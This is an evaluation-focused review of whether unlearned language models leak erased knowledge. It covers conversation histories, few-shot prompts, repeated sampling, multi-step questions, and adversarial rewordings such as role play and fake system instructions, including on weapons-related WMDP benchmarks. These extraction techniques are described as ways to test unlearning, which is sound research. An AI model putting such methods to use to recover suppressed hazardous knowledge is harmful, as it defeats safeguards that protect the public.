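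Neither family is consistently better. GA alone holds up better than NPO alone on Llama but worse on Zephyr. With a retain term or KL penalty, every GA and NPO model gains between 4 and 10 points after this history. Across both topics and all three settings, the GA model gains more in six of the twelve matched pairs and the NPO model in the other six.

The original Llama also improved, from 67.32% to 73.92%, so a warm-up helps even a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. Llama-NPO's gain of 6.0 points is slightly smaller than the original's 6.6. Its recovery is still evidence that some biosecurity knowledge remains, because without that knowledge its score would stay near 25% however familiar the format became.

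Some of the gain seems to come from the conversation partly restoring the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, which unlearning had damaged. After the sociology questions with options, Llama-NPO's biosecurity score rose by 6.5 points, but its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, rose by 8.1.

### Models that stay on one letter

The stability of Llama-GA and Zephyr-NPO is poor evidence that they have forgotten anything. In the correction test on biosecurity, these two were the most rigid of the twelve GA and NPO models. They repeated about 40% of the answers that the user called wrong, yet got most of those questions right once their first choice was barred. (The cybersecurity results fit this pattern only partly, since the Zephyr-NPO models there changed most of their answers when corrected but gained less than a point from earlier conversation.)

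A biosecurity score of 24.67%, or 314 right answers out of 1,273, occurs nine times in the table, across six different models. On cybersecurity, 26.57% occurs 13 times. So many identical scores suggest that the models were doing the same thing, probably picking one letter for every question. Pan and Wang don't report which letters the models chose, but if this inference is right, Zephyr-NPO's score is almost no evidence of what it knows about biosecurity.

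### Format matters as well as topic

On Zephyr, the format of the earlier questions matters more than their topic. Five multiple-choice questions about sociology raised Zephyr-GA to 31.34%, while five open questions about biosecurity left it at 24.67%. A multiple-choice history contains several letters as correct answers, which may weaken the model's tendency to pick one letter. Open questions contain no answer letters, so they would not affect that tendency. Topic still matters when the format matches, especially for NPO with a KL penalty, which reached 26.08% after sociology questions and 35.04% after biosecurity ones.

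Almost any earlier conversation raises Llama's score. Llama-NPO gained between 4 and 7 points after each of the four kinds, including open questions about sociology, which share neither topic nor format with the test. The sociology conversations can't have supplied any biosecurity facts, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

On cybersecurity, earlier questions on the same topic sometimes led to less recovery than unrelated ones. Llama-GA's score rose from 24.71% to 28.23% after multiple-choice sociology questions, but only to 25.52% after multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. The unlearned model may react to words from the forget set anywhere in the conversation, so that on-topic questions trigger the suppression again. This weakness is stronger in RMU, whose scores fell after every on-topic history towards what it would get by always choosing the same letter. Its general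 knowledge collapsed too.

### Conversation compared with worked examples

Pan and Wang also replaced the live conversation with five worked examples, a standard technique called few-shot prompting. Each example is a question with its correct answer filled in as the model's reply, and the same five precede every test question. These are the biosecurity results for the history that matches the test in topic and format, and for the one that matches only in topic.

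| Model | Conversation, four options | Worked examples, four options | Conversation, open | Worked examples, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 73.92 | 73.76 | 73.13 | 74.31 |
| Llama, GA | 25.53 | 27.26 | 26.16 | 25.06 |
| Llama, NPO | 31.26 | 35.19 | 31.03 | 25.77 |
| Zephyr, GA | 33.62 | 34.25 | 24.67 | 24.90 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.98 | 26.08 | 24.74 | 24.59 |
| Zephyr, NPO+GD | 33.54 | 37.94 | 24.67 | 24.90 |

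Worked examples recover more than conversation when they include answer options, but less on Llama when they don't. Language models tend to continue the pattern in front of them, which may explain the first result. The examples show a "model" that is always right, while an unlearned model in a live conversation has just got most of its answers wrong. It is less clear why open conversation helps Llama-NPO when open examples don't. The corrections might matter, since only the conversation contains them, but the experiment did not test conversation without corrections.

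The scores appear to cover all 1,273 questions, so the test may include the five examples. Their inclusion could account for at most 0.4 points.

An earlier experiment points to the same effect of format. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to forget biology with LLMU, which here means gradient ascent plus a KL penalty. When the prompt included five solved college chemistry questions, the model's accuracy on biology rose from 11.7% to 39.6%. The 11.7% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because replies that name no option count as wrong. The model answered about a fifth of the questions without the examples and about three fifths with them. On the questions it answered, its accuracy rose from 57% to 64%, compared with 70% for the original model. The examples mainly got the model to answer, and much of the knowledge had been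 there throughout. The 39.6% is the best result from a range of prompts, so a typical prompt would recover less.

Worked examples in the prompt don't always bring the answer back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's score on the forgotten task from 78.9 to 0. Five examples from the forget set did not bring the knowledge back, but further training restored the score to 78.2. The prompt's failure is perhaps to be expected with a model that gradient ascent has altered so heavily.

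### When the user supplies facts

In Pan and Wang's conversations, the user corrects mistakes but never gives the answer to the test question. Real users often supply part of it. If a user mentions that Benedikt Oyarzun's family lived by the harbour and then asks about the father's job, a correct reply might be an inference, a lucky guess or a leak of the erased information.

The retrained reference is again the control. Let $c$ be everything the user has said so far, $q$ the question and $a$ the forgotten answer. The useful quantity is

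$$\Delta(c)=p_u(a\mid q,c)-p^*(a\mid q,c),$$

the probability of the answer under the unlearned model minus its probability under the reference. If $\Delta$ is clearly above zero, the user's words have brought out something the model still held. If it is near zero, the model is only using what the user supplied. If it is well below zero, unlearning has gone too far, because a model that never saw the data would do better.

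### Repeating a fact that the user has just stated

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested whether unlearned models can still use a forgotten fact when it is in the prompt. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B to forget 10 TOFU authors, then asked about those authors with and without the original answer as context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded each reply as right or wrong, and agreed with a human grader on 97.5% of a sample of 120.

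The table shows the share of Gemma's answers that were correct. UNDIAL trains the model towards altered word probabilities instead of penalizing the old answer.

| Method | Right without the fact | Right with the fact in the prompt | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| DPO | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
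| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

GA alone also scored close to zero when the prompt included the fact, which is unsurprising because its utility had collapsed. RMU's failure is more surprising because its utility is the highest in the table, yet it couldn't repeat a sentence about a forgotten author from the prompt. When the prompt stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, the RMU model produced a string of repeated syllables, while the NPO model replied in fluent English that she grew up in Tokyo.

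These failures show that suppression can extend well beyond the bare question used in training. The preference-based methods do much better than GradDiff here. Part of their lead comes from forgetting less, since SimNPO answered 38% of the questions correctly without help. But assuming NPO still correctly answered the questions it could answer without help, it used the supplied fact on about three quarters of the rest, while GradDiff used it on none.

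Peng and colleagues repair the damage with a third training term, alongside the forget and retain terms:

$$\mathcal{C}=\operatorname{avg}_{(q,c)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot\mid q,c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot\mid q,c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the forgotten fact, $p_w$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model. The term is zero when the two models respond identically to prompts that state the fact. Adding the term raised the share of correct answers when the prompt stated the fact from 0 to 0.99 for RMU, from 0 to 0.95 for GradDiff and from 0.81 to 0.98 for NPO.

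Adding the new term weakened forgetting by a small but not always negligible amount. Without the fact in the prompt, GradDiff still answered nothing and RMU almost nothing, but NPO's score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.20 on Qwen. Both increases equal the 0.06 limit that Peng and colleagues set when choosing the term's strength. The term also trains the unlearned model to copy the original model, which retains everything in the forget set. This carries no risk of a leak when the prompt states the complete answer, but when a user gives only part of it, the original model would fill in the rest, and the unlearned model might learn to do the same. Peng and colleagues leave conversations of several turns to future work.

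### Inferring a fact that the user has withheld

A model can sometimes deduce a forgotten fact from others. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a fact deeply unlearned only if it can't be deduced, using any rule, from the facts the model retains. Suppose a model has forgotten who Oyarzun's father was but retains the names of Oyarzun's mother and her husband. It can still deduce the father's name in one step, using the rule that the mother's husband is the father.

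In one example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), unlearning greatly reduced a model's confidence that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns the building. A second language model, acting as evaluator, inferred the forgotten fact from those two. The inference is only a good guess, since companies own plenty of buildings designed by someone else. The study also found that when unlearning preserved over 80% of the neighbouring facts, most of the material for such inferences survived too, so unlearning that damages little else leaves more clues behind. For this reason, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looks for the supporting facts that a method must also remove, and notes that TOFU and MUSE don't test for this kind of reconstruction.

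In a conversation, the user can provide the clues. In an early test of this from *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), a model that has unlearned Harry Potter receives a one-paragraph summary of the series and then answers questions. The summary names Hogwarts, Voldemort and the three main characters, so repeating those names doesn't show that the model remembers the books. One of the paper's grading rubrics is based on names and details that are unique to the books and absent from the prompt, which is a sensible substitute when there is no retrained model to compare against.

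Peng and colleagues tested something close to inference by replacing the plain statement with a longer paragraph written by GPT-4o-mini. When the question is which genre Hina Ameen writes in, for example, the paragraph describes her work on sediments and minerals without giving the answer outright. The NPO model answered 75% of these questions correctly, compared with 23.5% without any context, and the RMU model answered 1%. The NPO model can evidently use indirect information, but without a retrained reference model we can't tell how many of the extra correct answers came from reading the paragraph and how many from memory.

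Another of their tests comes closer to separating the two, although they present it as a test of robustness. The prompt contains the true statement and between one and five false ones in similar words. A model that had no memory of the author and chose at random would be right half the time with one false statement and a sixth of the time with five. NPO scored 57.5% in both cases, so it was plainly not choosing at random. Surviving memory would produce this result, but so would a habit of relying on the first statement, because the true one seems to have come first. Shuffling the statements and running the same prompts on the retrained reference would show which explanation is right.

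### Being taught over several turns

In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used unlearning to create an artificial pupil for people to practise teaching. They wanted it to recover what it had forgotten, and checked whether it could learn. They trained Mistral-7B to forget up to half of its questions on common Python topics by steering it towards plausible wrong answers, a method that is neither gradient-based nor preference-based. Accuracy on separate questions about the same topics fell from about 85% to about 75% at the mildest setting and to below 50% at the strongest.

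A second model then coached the unlearned models. When one answered a question wrongly, the coach explained the concept and the model tried again. The model that had forgotten least began to recover in the early rounds, while those that had forgotten more gave wrong answers for long stretches. In one case, a model first answered that Python's "raise … from" construction hides the original error for security. After the lesson, it correctly answered that the construction links the new error to the original one.

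Between attempts, Song and colleagues trained the pupil's weights on the dialogue, which doesn't happen in an ordinary chat, so the result doesn't show that explanations in a chat window would work by themselves. It is relevant to a developer who later trains a model on its users' conversations, since those could teach the forgotten material again. The study also has no pupil that never knew Python, so we can't tell recovery from ordinary learning. There seems to be no published test of teaching a GA or NPO model a forgotten topic over several turns without changing its weights.

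### A failure of unlearning or a requirement of usefulness?

Researchers disagree about whether an unlearned model should be able to use forgotten facts that a user supplies. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) treat this ability as a reason not to rely on unlearning. In their toy example, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer can erase "tiger" completely, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about it again. Similarly, a model that retains ordinary chemistry could reason about a bomb described under another name. Even perfect retraining wouldn't prevent this, so they conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They argue from examples and do not test an unlearned model.

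Peng and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a model should work normally when a user supplies the erased information. For example, a publisher may have a chapter removed from a model's weights, and a reader who owns the book may later paste in a page and ask for a summary. Someone who has had their own records erased may also upload them and want help.

The two positions concern different material, so they conflict less than they seem to. Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to content that a developer wants no one to use, and exclude privacy. Peng and colleagues limit theirs to harmless content that the law or a licence protects. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns against mixing these aims, since a model can combine what remains after removal into something new.

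Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would resolve the dispute by reserving the word "unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the forget set. Under that definition Peng and colleagues are right, because a retrained model can still use a fact stated in its prompt, and an unlearned model that can't has lost too much. WMDP falls outside the definition because it measures whether a capability is gone, not whether the influence of particular documents is. Preventing a model from using facts supplied in the prompt may be a reasonable aim for weapons knowledge, but it needs a different name and test. Models trained with RMU and GradDiff would do well on a crude version of that test, since they can't use even a plainly stated fact. That result wouldn't show whether they could withstand a description that avoids the forget set's vocabulary, as in the bomb example.

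How a benchmark defines a leak can reverse the result of a comparison between GA and NPO. A benchmark that counts every correct answer after a follow-up as a leak would give GradDiff a perfect score on Peng and colleagues' prompts and penalize NPO for using information in those prompts.

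## Does the answer come back when the user asks again, rephrases or goes step by step?

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable next token. The same question then gets the same answer every time, so asking twice reveals nothing new. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability, and a second try can turn out differently. Suppose 5% of a model's answers about Benedikt Oyarzun's father mention that he was a ferry mechanic. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 mentions it is

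$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn this idea into a measure. They sample $k$ answers to a question, score each from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals, and take the highest score:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]$$

If every score is either 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the $k$ answers gives the fact away. To estimate it, they sample $n=200$ answers per question. If $c$ of those answers leak, the estimate is

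$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the 200 contain no leak. With 10 leaks in 200 answers and $k=20$, the estimate is 66%, slightly above the 64% in the example because it picks without replacement. Using all 200 answers gives a steadier result than sampling only 20 and keeping the worst.

### Repetition on TOFU

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to forget 20 TOFU authors, then asked all 400 questions about them. A small language model checked whether each answer implied the true one. The last column gives the average share of correct answers about the authors the model should remember.

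| Model | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 16 | Leak in 128 | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 72% | 89% | 37% |
| Retrained reference | 17% | 45% | 62% | 38% |
| GradDiff | 26% | 65% | 84% | 36% |
| NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% | 37% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 37% | 55% | 35% |

BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as two linked optimization problems. The experiment did not include plain GA. SimNPO leaked in 25% of single answers and RMU in 29%. The original model leaked in 31% in the same comparison, so neither method had removed much of the information to begin with.

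The retrained reference model was never trained on the facts, yet within 128 tries it gave the right answer to 62% of the questions. Many TOFU facts, such as an author's genre or a parent's profession, are easy to guess, and the automatic check may also accept some wrong answers. So most of NPO's 75% would have occurred even if the model had retained none of the facts.

With one answer, NPO's leakage is about 31% of the way from the retrained reference to the original model, and with 128 answers it is 47% of the way. Repetition therefore reveals knowledge in the NPO model that a single answer misses. GradDiff's leakage rises only from 77% to 81%, because GradDiff removed so little knowledge that one answer already showed most of what remained.

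Leakage also grows more slowly than the 5% example suggests. If NPO's 21% applied equally to every question, 16 answers would leak 98% of the facts, but the measured figure is 56%. Some questions leak almost every time and others almost never. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the growth with a simple curve,

$$L_k=1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma},$$

where $L_k$ is leak@k and a larger $\gamma$ means faster growth. Their values are 0.16 for the retrained reference, 0.22 for NPO and 0.29 for GradDiff. Each doubling of the number of answers therefore exposes about 10%, 14% and 18%, respectively, of the questions that had not leaked yet.

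An average over single answers would miss much of this. In one model, apparently NPO, greedy decoding leaked on 19% of the questions. With random sampling, the questions that had seemed safe leaked in 11% of answers, while those that had leaked before leaked again in only 62%. These changes almost cancelled out, so the average rose only to about 20.5%.

The gap between NPO and GradDiff is much larger than the sampling noise. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated one evaluation with 25 random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.1 points with one sampled answer and 0.7 with 128. (They label the model RULE-GradDiff, their own method, but the scores match plain GradDiff.) The seeds changed only the sampling, so they don't show how much the result would vary across training runs.

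RULE-GradDiff leaked on only 4% of the questions within 128 answers, far below the retrained reference. A model that had never learned the facts would have guessed many more of them, though a developer who wants the model to withhold answers might prefer the lower rate.

### Who benefits from 128 answers?

Leak@k counts a leak even if the user can't tell which answer is right. Suppose someone asks about Oyarzun's father 20 times and gets "clockmaker" twelve times, "schoolteacher" seven times and "ferry mechanic" once. The right answer is among them, but the user can't identify it, and choosing the most common answer would give the wrong profession. Asking repeatedly helps mainly when the user can check each answer, as with a password, an address or a piece of code.

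A person whose data the developer promised to erase can be exposed even if no user asks twice. A chatbot that answers the same question for thousands of users produces thousands of samples, so at least one user will probably see the true answer.

The samples in leak@k also come from separate conversations, so the metric describes a user who starts a new chat for each attempt. When a user repeats a question within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and it may copy them. Tran's tests of an ordinary model suggest that repeating a question this way achieves little.

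Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, and top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. With top-p at 0.2, NPO's leakage on TOFU barely grew with repetition even at a temperature of 1, presumably because the set usually contained only one token. With top-p at 1, leakage grew even at a temperature of 0.2.

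One example question asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv in 1930. With both settings at 0.2, the most revealing of NPO's 128 answers was "Amos Golan", the same wrong name the retrained reference gave. With top-p at 1, the most revealing answer was the true name, Moshe Ben-David. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of leak by narrowing the sampling, but not if users run the model themselves and choose the settings.

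### Repetition on MUSE and WMDP

The test on MUSE's news articles used Llama-2-7B and 100 questions. The score was the share of the true answer's words that appeared in the reply.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers | Material to retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 87% | 97% | 32% |
| GradDiff | 22% | 63% | 93% | 21% |
| NPO | 23% | 77% | 94% | 30% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 81% | 95% | 30% |
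| BLUR-NPO | 12% | 54% | 79% | 24% |

GradDiff and NPO leak about equally in the first answer, but GradDiff leaks less by the sixteenth. GradDiff also scores much lower on the material the model should retain, so part of this advantage probably comes from damage to the model. At 128 answers, all three basic methods leak about as much as the original model, and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

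Here too, some right answers are due to luck. In three of the paper's examples, the retrained model also gave the right answer within 64 or 128 tries. One of them asked which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, and a reader could guess the answer, 669.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also measured the probability of each token in a leaked answer. One question asked the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which was £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave "4" a probability of 0.18. Once it had written "4", the probability of "5" was 0.64, and that of the final zero was 0.86. These figures come from only two leaking answers, but they illustrate the weakness in NPO's shared weight, which can shrink once the start of an answer has become unlikely, even if the words that follow are still likely.

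Reisizadeh and colleagues tested NPO and RMU versions of Zephyr-7B, but no GA method, on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The NPO model scored 26% regardless of how many answers they sampled or which settings they used. When they removed the options and let it write freely, it produced gibberish. For example, when asked where peanuts are most often contaminated with a certain fungus, it wrote a string of placeholders followed by a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance. The paper describes this both as excessive forgetting and as robust unlearning. Excessive forgetting seems the right description, since the model couldn't have revealed an answer without being able to write a coherent sentence.

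RMU's accuracy rose with the number of answers sampled. On multiple-choice questions, this is weak evidence that the erased information came back, because random guessing among four options would get at least one right answer in 16 tries 99% of the time. RMU's free-text answers are better evidence. A language model judge found more hazardous content in them as the number of samples grew, though only when the sampling was highly random.

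### Five tries with plain gradient ascent

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison with plain GA in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. For each question that an unlearned model no longer answered, they sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.8 and counted the fact as recovered if any was right.

On Llama-3.1-8B, GA and NPO each removed 72% of the model's accuracy on direct questions. Five tries recovered 42% of the forgotten answers for GA and 49% for NPO. On Qwen3-14B, GA removed 29% of the accuracy and NPO 28%, and five tries recovered 18% of the forgotten answers for GA and 30% for NPO. On Qwen3-32B, recovery was higher for GA, at 83% compared with 39% for NPO, but GA had removed only 18% of that model's accuracy, while NPO had removed 59%.

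GA did better on the two models where the methods produced equal forgetting, while NPO did better in the two comparisons where the gradient-based method produced less forgetting (Qwen3-32B here and GradDiff on TOFU). The strength of the unlearning training seems to matter more than whether the method is gradient-based or preference-based. Qian and colleagues tuned each method separately for each model, so whether the methods were matched on forgetting was partly chance. They also did not score a retrained reference to account for lucky guesses, which make up some of the recovered answers.

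### Questions that take several steps

A user can also reach a forgotten fact through indirect questions. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, build such questions from what the model knew before unlearning. They ask the original model about a person and break its answers into short facts, such as "Stephen King wrote *The Shining*". They then ask about the people and things in those facts, and repeat the process with fewer of them at each step. This produces a network of facts with about 140 people, works and other items for each person in RWKU, the benchmark of famous people.

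Shah and colleagues turn paths through this network into questions. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one step, while asking who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance takes two, because the model has to identify the book before naming its author. They use only questions the original model can answer, and sample 100 for each number of steps.

They tested GA, DPO and NPO, each alone, with ordinary training on a retain set, and with a KL penalty. For DPO, the preferred answer was "I don't know". The other three methods were task vectors, which subtract a learned change from the weights; ULD, which subtracts the predictions of a small assistant model; and a prompt that tells the model to forget. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on RWKU. The last column averages three tests of knowledge the model should keep.

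| Method | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.7 |
| GA | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 53.1 |
| GradDiff | 21.8 | 25.7 | 32.5 | 73.5 |
| GA+KL | 22.3 | 26.2 | 33.0 | 74.0 |
| DPO | 22.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 55.5 |
| DPO with retain term | 25.2 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 70.8 |
| DPO+KL | 26.4 | 32.7 | 36.1 | 71.5 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 | 55.8 |
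| NPO with retain term | 16.3 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 72.6 |
| NPO+KL | 17.8 | 22.3 | 31.4 | 74.8 |

Questions with more steps are harder for the original model but easier for every unlearned one. The GA model answers 20% as many one-step questions as the original but 37% as many three-step questions. For NPO, the share rises from 16% to 37%. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern on Phi-4-mini and Granite-3.2-8B, and on the TOFU benchmark. They attribute it to unlearning that disrupts the layers a direct question depends on but leaves other routes to the answer open.

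Among the preference-based methods, NPO leaked less than GA in 33 of 36 matched comparisons, while DPO leaked more than GA in all 36. The comparisons cover the three models on RWKU and one on TOFU, each with three question lengths and three training settings. DPO's result fits its loss, which can shrink once the model has learned to refuse, however likely the old answer remains. Greater damage to the model doesn't explain NPO's lower leakage, because the GA and NPO models retained about the same amount of other knowledge when trained with a retain term or KL penalty.

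But the lead is small and shrinks as the questions require more steps. On Llama it is 3 to 5.5 points for one-step questions and at most 1.6 for three-step ones, which is well within the sampling error for 100 questions. The three exceptions are all three-step questions on TOFU, where NPO answered 33% to 34% correctly and GA 29% to 31%. In all 12 matched pairs, accuracy rose more from one step to three for NPO than for GA. NPO's suppression apparently carries over less well from direct to indirect questions, as one would expect if its updates get smaller once the direct answer has become unlikely.

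Guessing may explain part of this. Nearly all the methods, including the one that only uses a prompt, score between 28% and 36% on RWKU's three-step questions, which may be roughly what a model could get by guessing from the clues in a long question. RWKU has no retrained reference model to check this against. TOFU has one, but Shah and colleagues did not score it.

They also tried two variations on the two-step questions. Calling someone or something in the question by another name, such as "Stephen Edwin King", raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 29.4%. Prompting the model to solve the question step by step left the average almost unchanged, at 26.9%. It raised accuracy slightly for some methods and lowered it for others, including plain GA (23.8% to 22.4%) and plain NPO (22.9% to 22.3%).

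In that test, the model did all the steps within one reply. When a user asks for the steps one at a time, each answer becomes part of the conversation, and the model can build on it. Neither of the two benchmarks of indirect questions tests this.

### Six ways to reason towards a fact

Questions that chain facts together are only one kind of indirect question. Qian and colleagues use six kinds, named after rules of logic. They take facts from the Harry Potter books and from MQuAKE, a dataset built on Wikidata, and combine those that fit each pattern. GPT-4o writes the questions, with instructions to leave out the connecting fact. A typical question is on which continent a man named Louis Joseph held citizenship, with no mention of France. Other language models then check that each question breaks down into the intended facts and has only one answer.

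The table gives the percentage of the original model's accuracy that unlearning removed, so a higher number means more forgetting. Qian and colleagues call this measure forget quality, but it is unrelated to TOFU's score of the same name.

| Question type | Llama-3.1-8B, GA | Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Qwen3-14B, GA | Qwen3-14B, NPO | Qwen3-32B, GA | Qwen3-32B, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 17.6 | 58.9 |
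| Chain of facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 24.1 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| General rule applied to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 29.8 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 55.0 |
| Same thing under another name | 69.1 | 59.9 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| Property that two things share | 74.7 | 44.3 | 52.3 | 33.2 | 25.4 | 66.1 |
| Ruling out alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 17.6 | 15.9 |
| Reasoning back from a negative | 88.6 | 26.8 | 84.0 | 51.9 | 55.5 | 41.8 |

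Questions that rule out alternatives are the most effective, or nearly the most effective, at recovering information erased by either method on all three models. GA and NPO cut Llama's accuracy by 72% on direct questions but by only about a third on questions that rule out alternatives. Part of this gap may come from lucky guesses, since ruling out alternatives leaves fewer answers to guess from.

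The last row tests reasoning that doesn't require the erased information. In one example from the Harry Potter set, the model is told that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that an unnamed person won't learn it, and has to say what follows. The question alone is enough to conclude that the person isn't his student. A model that fails here has lost some ability to reason or to understand the question, and may not have forgotten anything about Dumbledore. GA removed 89% of Llama's accuracy on this type of question and NPO removed 27%, which suggests that GA did much more general damage.

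Without that row, GA still resists indirect questions better on the two models where both methods had erased the same amount, leading in nine of ten comparisons. Five of those leads, four on Llama and one on Qwen3-14B, are larger than the sampling error of roughly five points. NPO's only lead is about one point. On Qwen3-32B, NPO is far ahead on most question types, but it had also erased much more.

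This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, who rank NPO ahead of GA. They trained both methods with the same learning rate, and NPO suppressed more answers to direct questions from the start. When the methods start out equal on direct questions, as in Qian and colleagues' first two models, GA keeps more of its suppression on indirect ones. In both studies, NPO loses more of its advantage on indirect questions, although GA's damage to the model could explain much of that.

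Combining both kinds of follow-up leaked more on Llama, where five tries at an indirect question recovered 56% of forgotten answers for GA and 59% for NPO, compared with 42% and 49% for direct questions. On Qwen3-14B, however, GA's rate fell from 18% to 12%. Some indirect questions also have few possible answers. A model that has forgotten Louis Joseph's country, for example, still has a good chance of naming the right continent, Europe, in five guesses.

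### Reworded and pressured prompts

Gupta and colleagues tested whether rewording a question brings the answer back in TOFU. They used NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget two authors, then rewrote all 40 questions about them in eight adversarial forms. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Before unlearning, the model leaked 87.5% of the time.

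| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU forget quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Average leakage | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Role play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Fake system instruction | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Direct | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Hypothetical | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
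| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Text completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

A forget quality of 0.999 means TOFU's test found essentially no difference between the SimNPO model and the retrained reference, yet three quarters of the adversarial prompts appear to recover the answer.

The scores probably overstate leakage. The threshold of 0.2 is low, and a false answer on TOFU can share most of its wording with the true one. Gupta and colleagues support their judge by citing its correlation of 0.92 with ROUGE, but this could equally mean that the judge gives high scores for the same shared wording. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. Of the other three, two were plausible but false answers that the judge had counted as leaks, and one was a real leak that it had missed with a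 score of 0.19, just below the threshold.

The study's main example is a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The SimNPO model correctly answered "Kuwait City, Kuwait", but a model that had never trained on this author could easily guess the same from the surname.

The results include a leakage score for the original model but not for the retrained reference. The reference's score would show how much of the 73% to 84% is guesswork and lenient judging. It might well be high, because even the direct prompts, the plainest of the eight types, leaked about 80% of the time in models that TOFU's test barely distinguished from the reference. The weak correlations between the four models' leakage scores, from −0.02 to 0.29, are evidence against guessing as the whole explanation, since easily guessed answers should leak in all four models. However, a noisy judge would also weaken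 the correlations.

With 40 questions, the differences among NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are too small to rank them. RMU leaks about 9 to 12 points more, mostly on multiple-choice, step-by-step and completion prompts. The study did not test GA or GradDiff, so it can't compare gradient-based with preference-based unlearning. Its attacks follow *REBEL* (2026), in which Rybak and colleagues found that models that scored well on standard tests could still leak under adversarial prompts.

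Translating the questions recovered much less. Gupta and colleagues put the 40 questions into seven languages without any pressure, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But this test counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE score was above 0.3, rather than relying on a judge's verdict. If the true answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with them and would be counted as forgotten. All four methods also had a leak rate of exactly 10% in German, perhaps because the same few replies contained matching names. The low overall rate is therefore weak evidence that translated questions are safe.

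The best available evidence on reworded prompts under plain GA is another test by Qian and colleagues. They used a type of reworded prompt called FocusOnKey on direct questions the models had forgotten. On the two models where GA and NPO had forgotten equally, the results were mixed. The prompts recovered 52% of the answers for GA and 31% for NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, but 9% for GA and 25% for NPO on Qwen3-14B. On Qwen3-32B, where GA had forgotten little, they recovered 95% for GA and 34% for NPO.

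## Does resisting follow-up queries show that the knowledge is gone?

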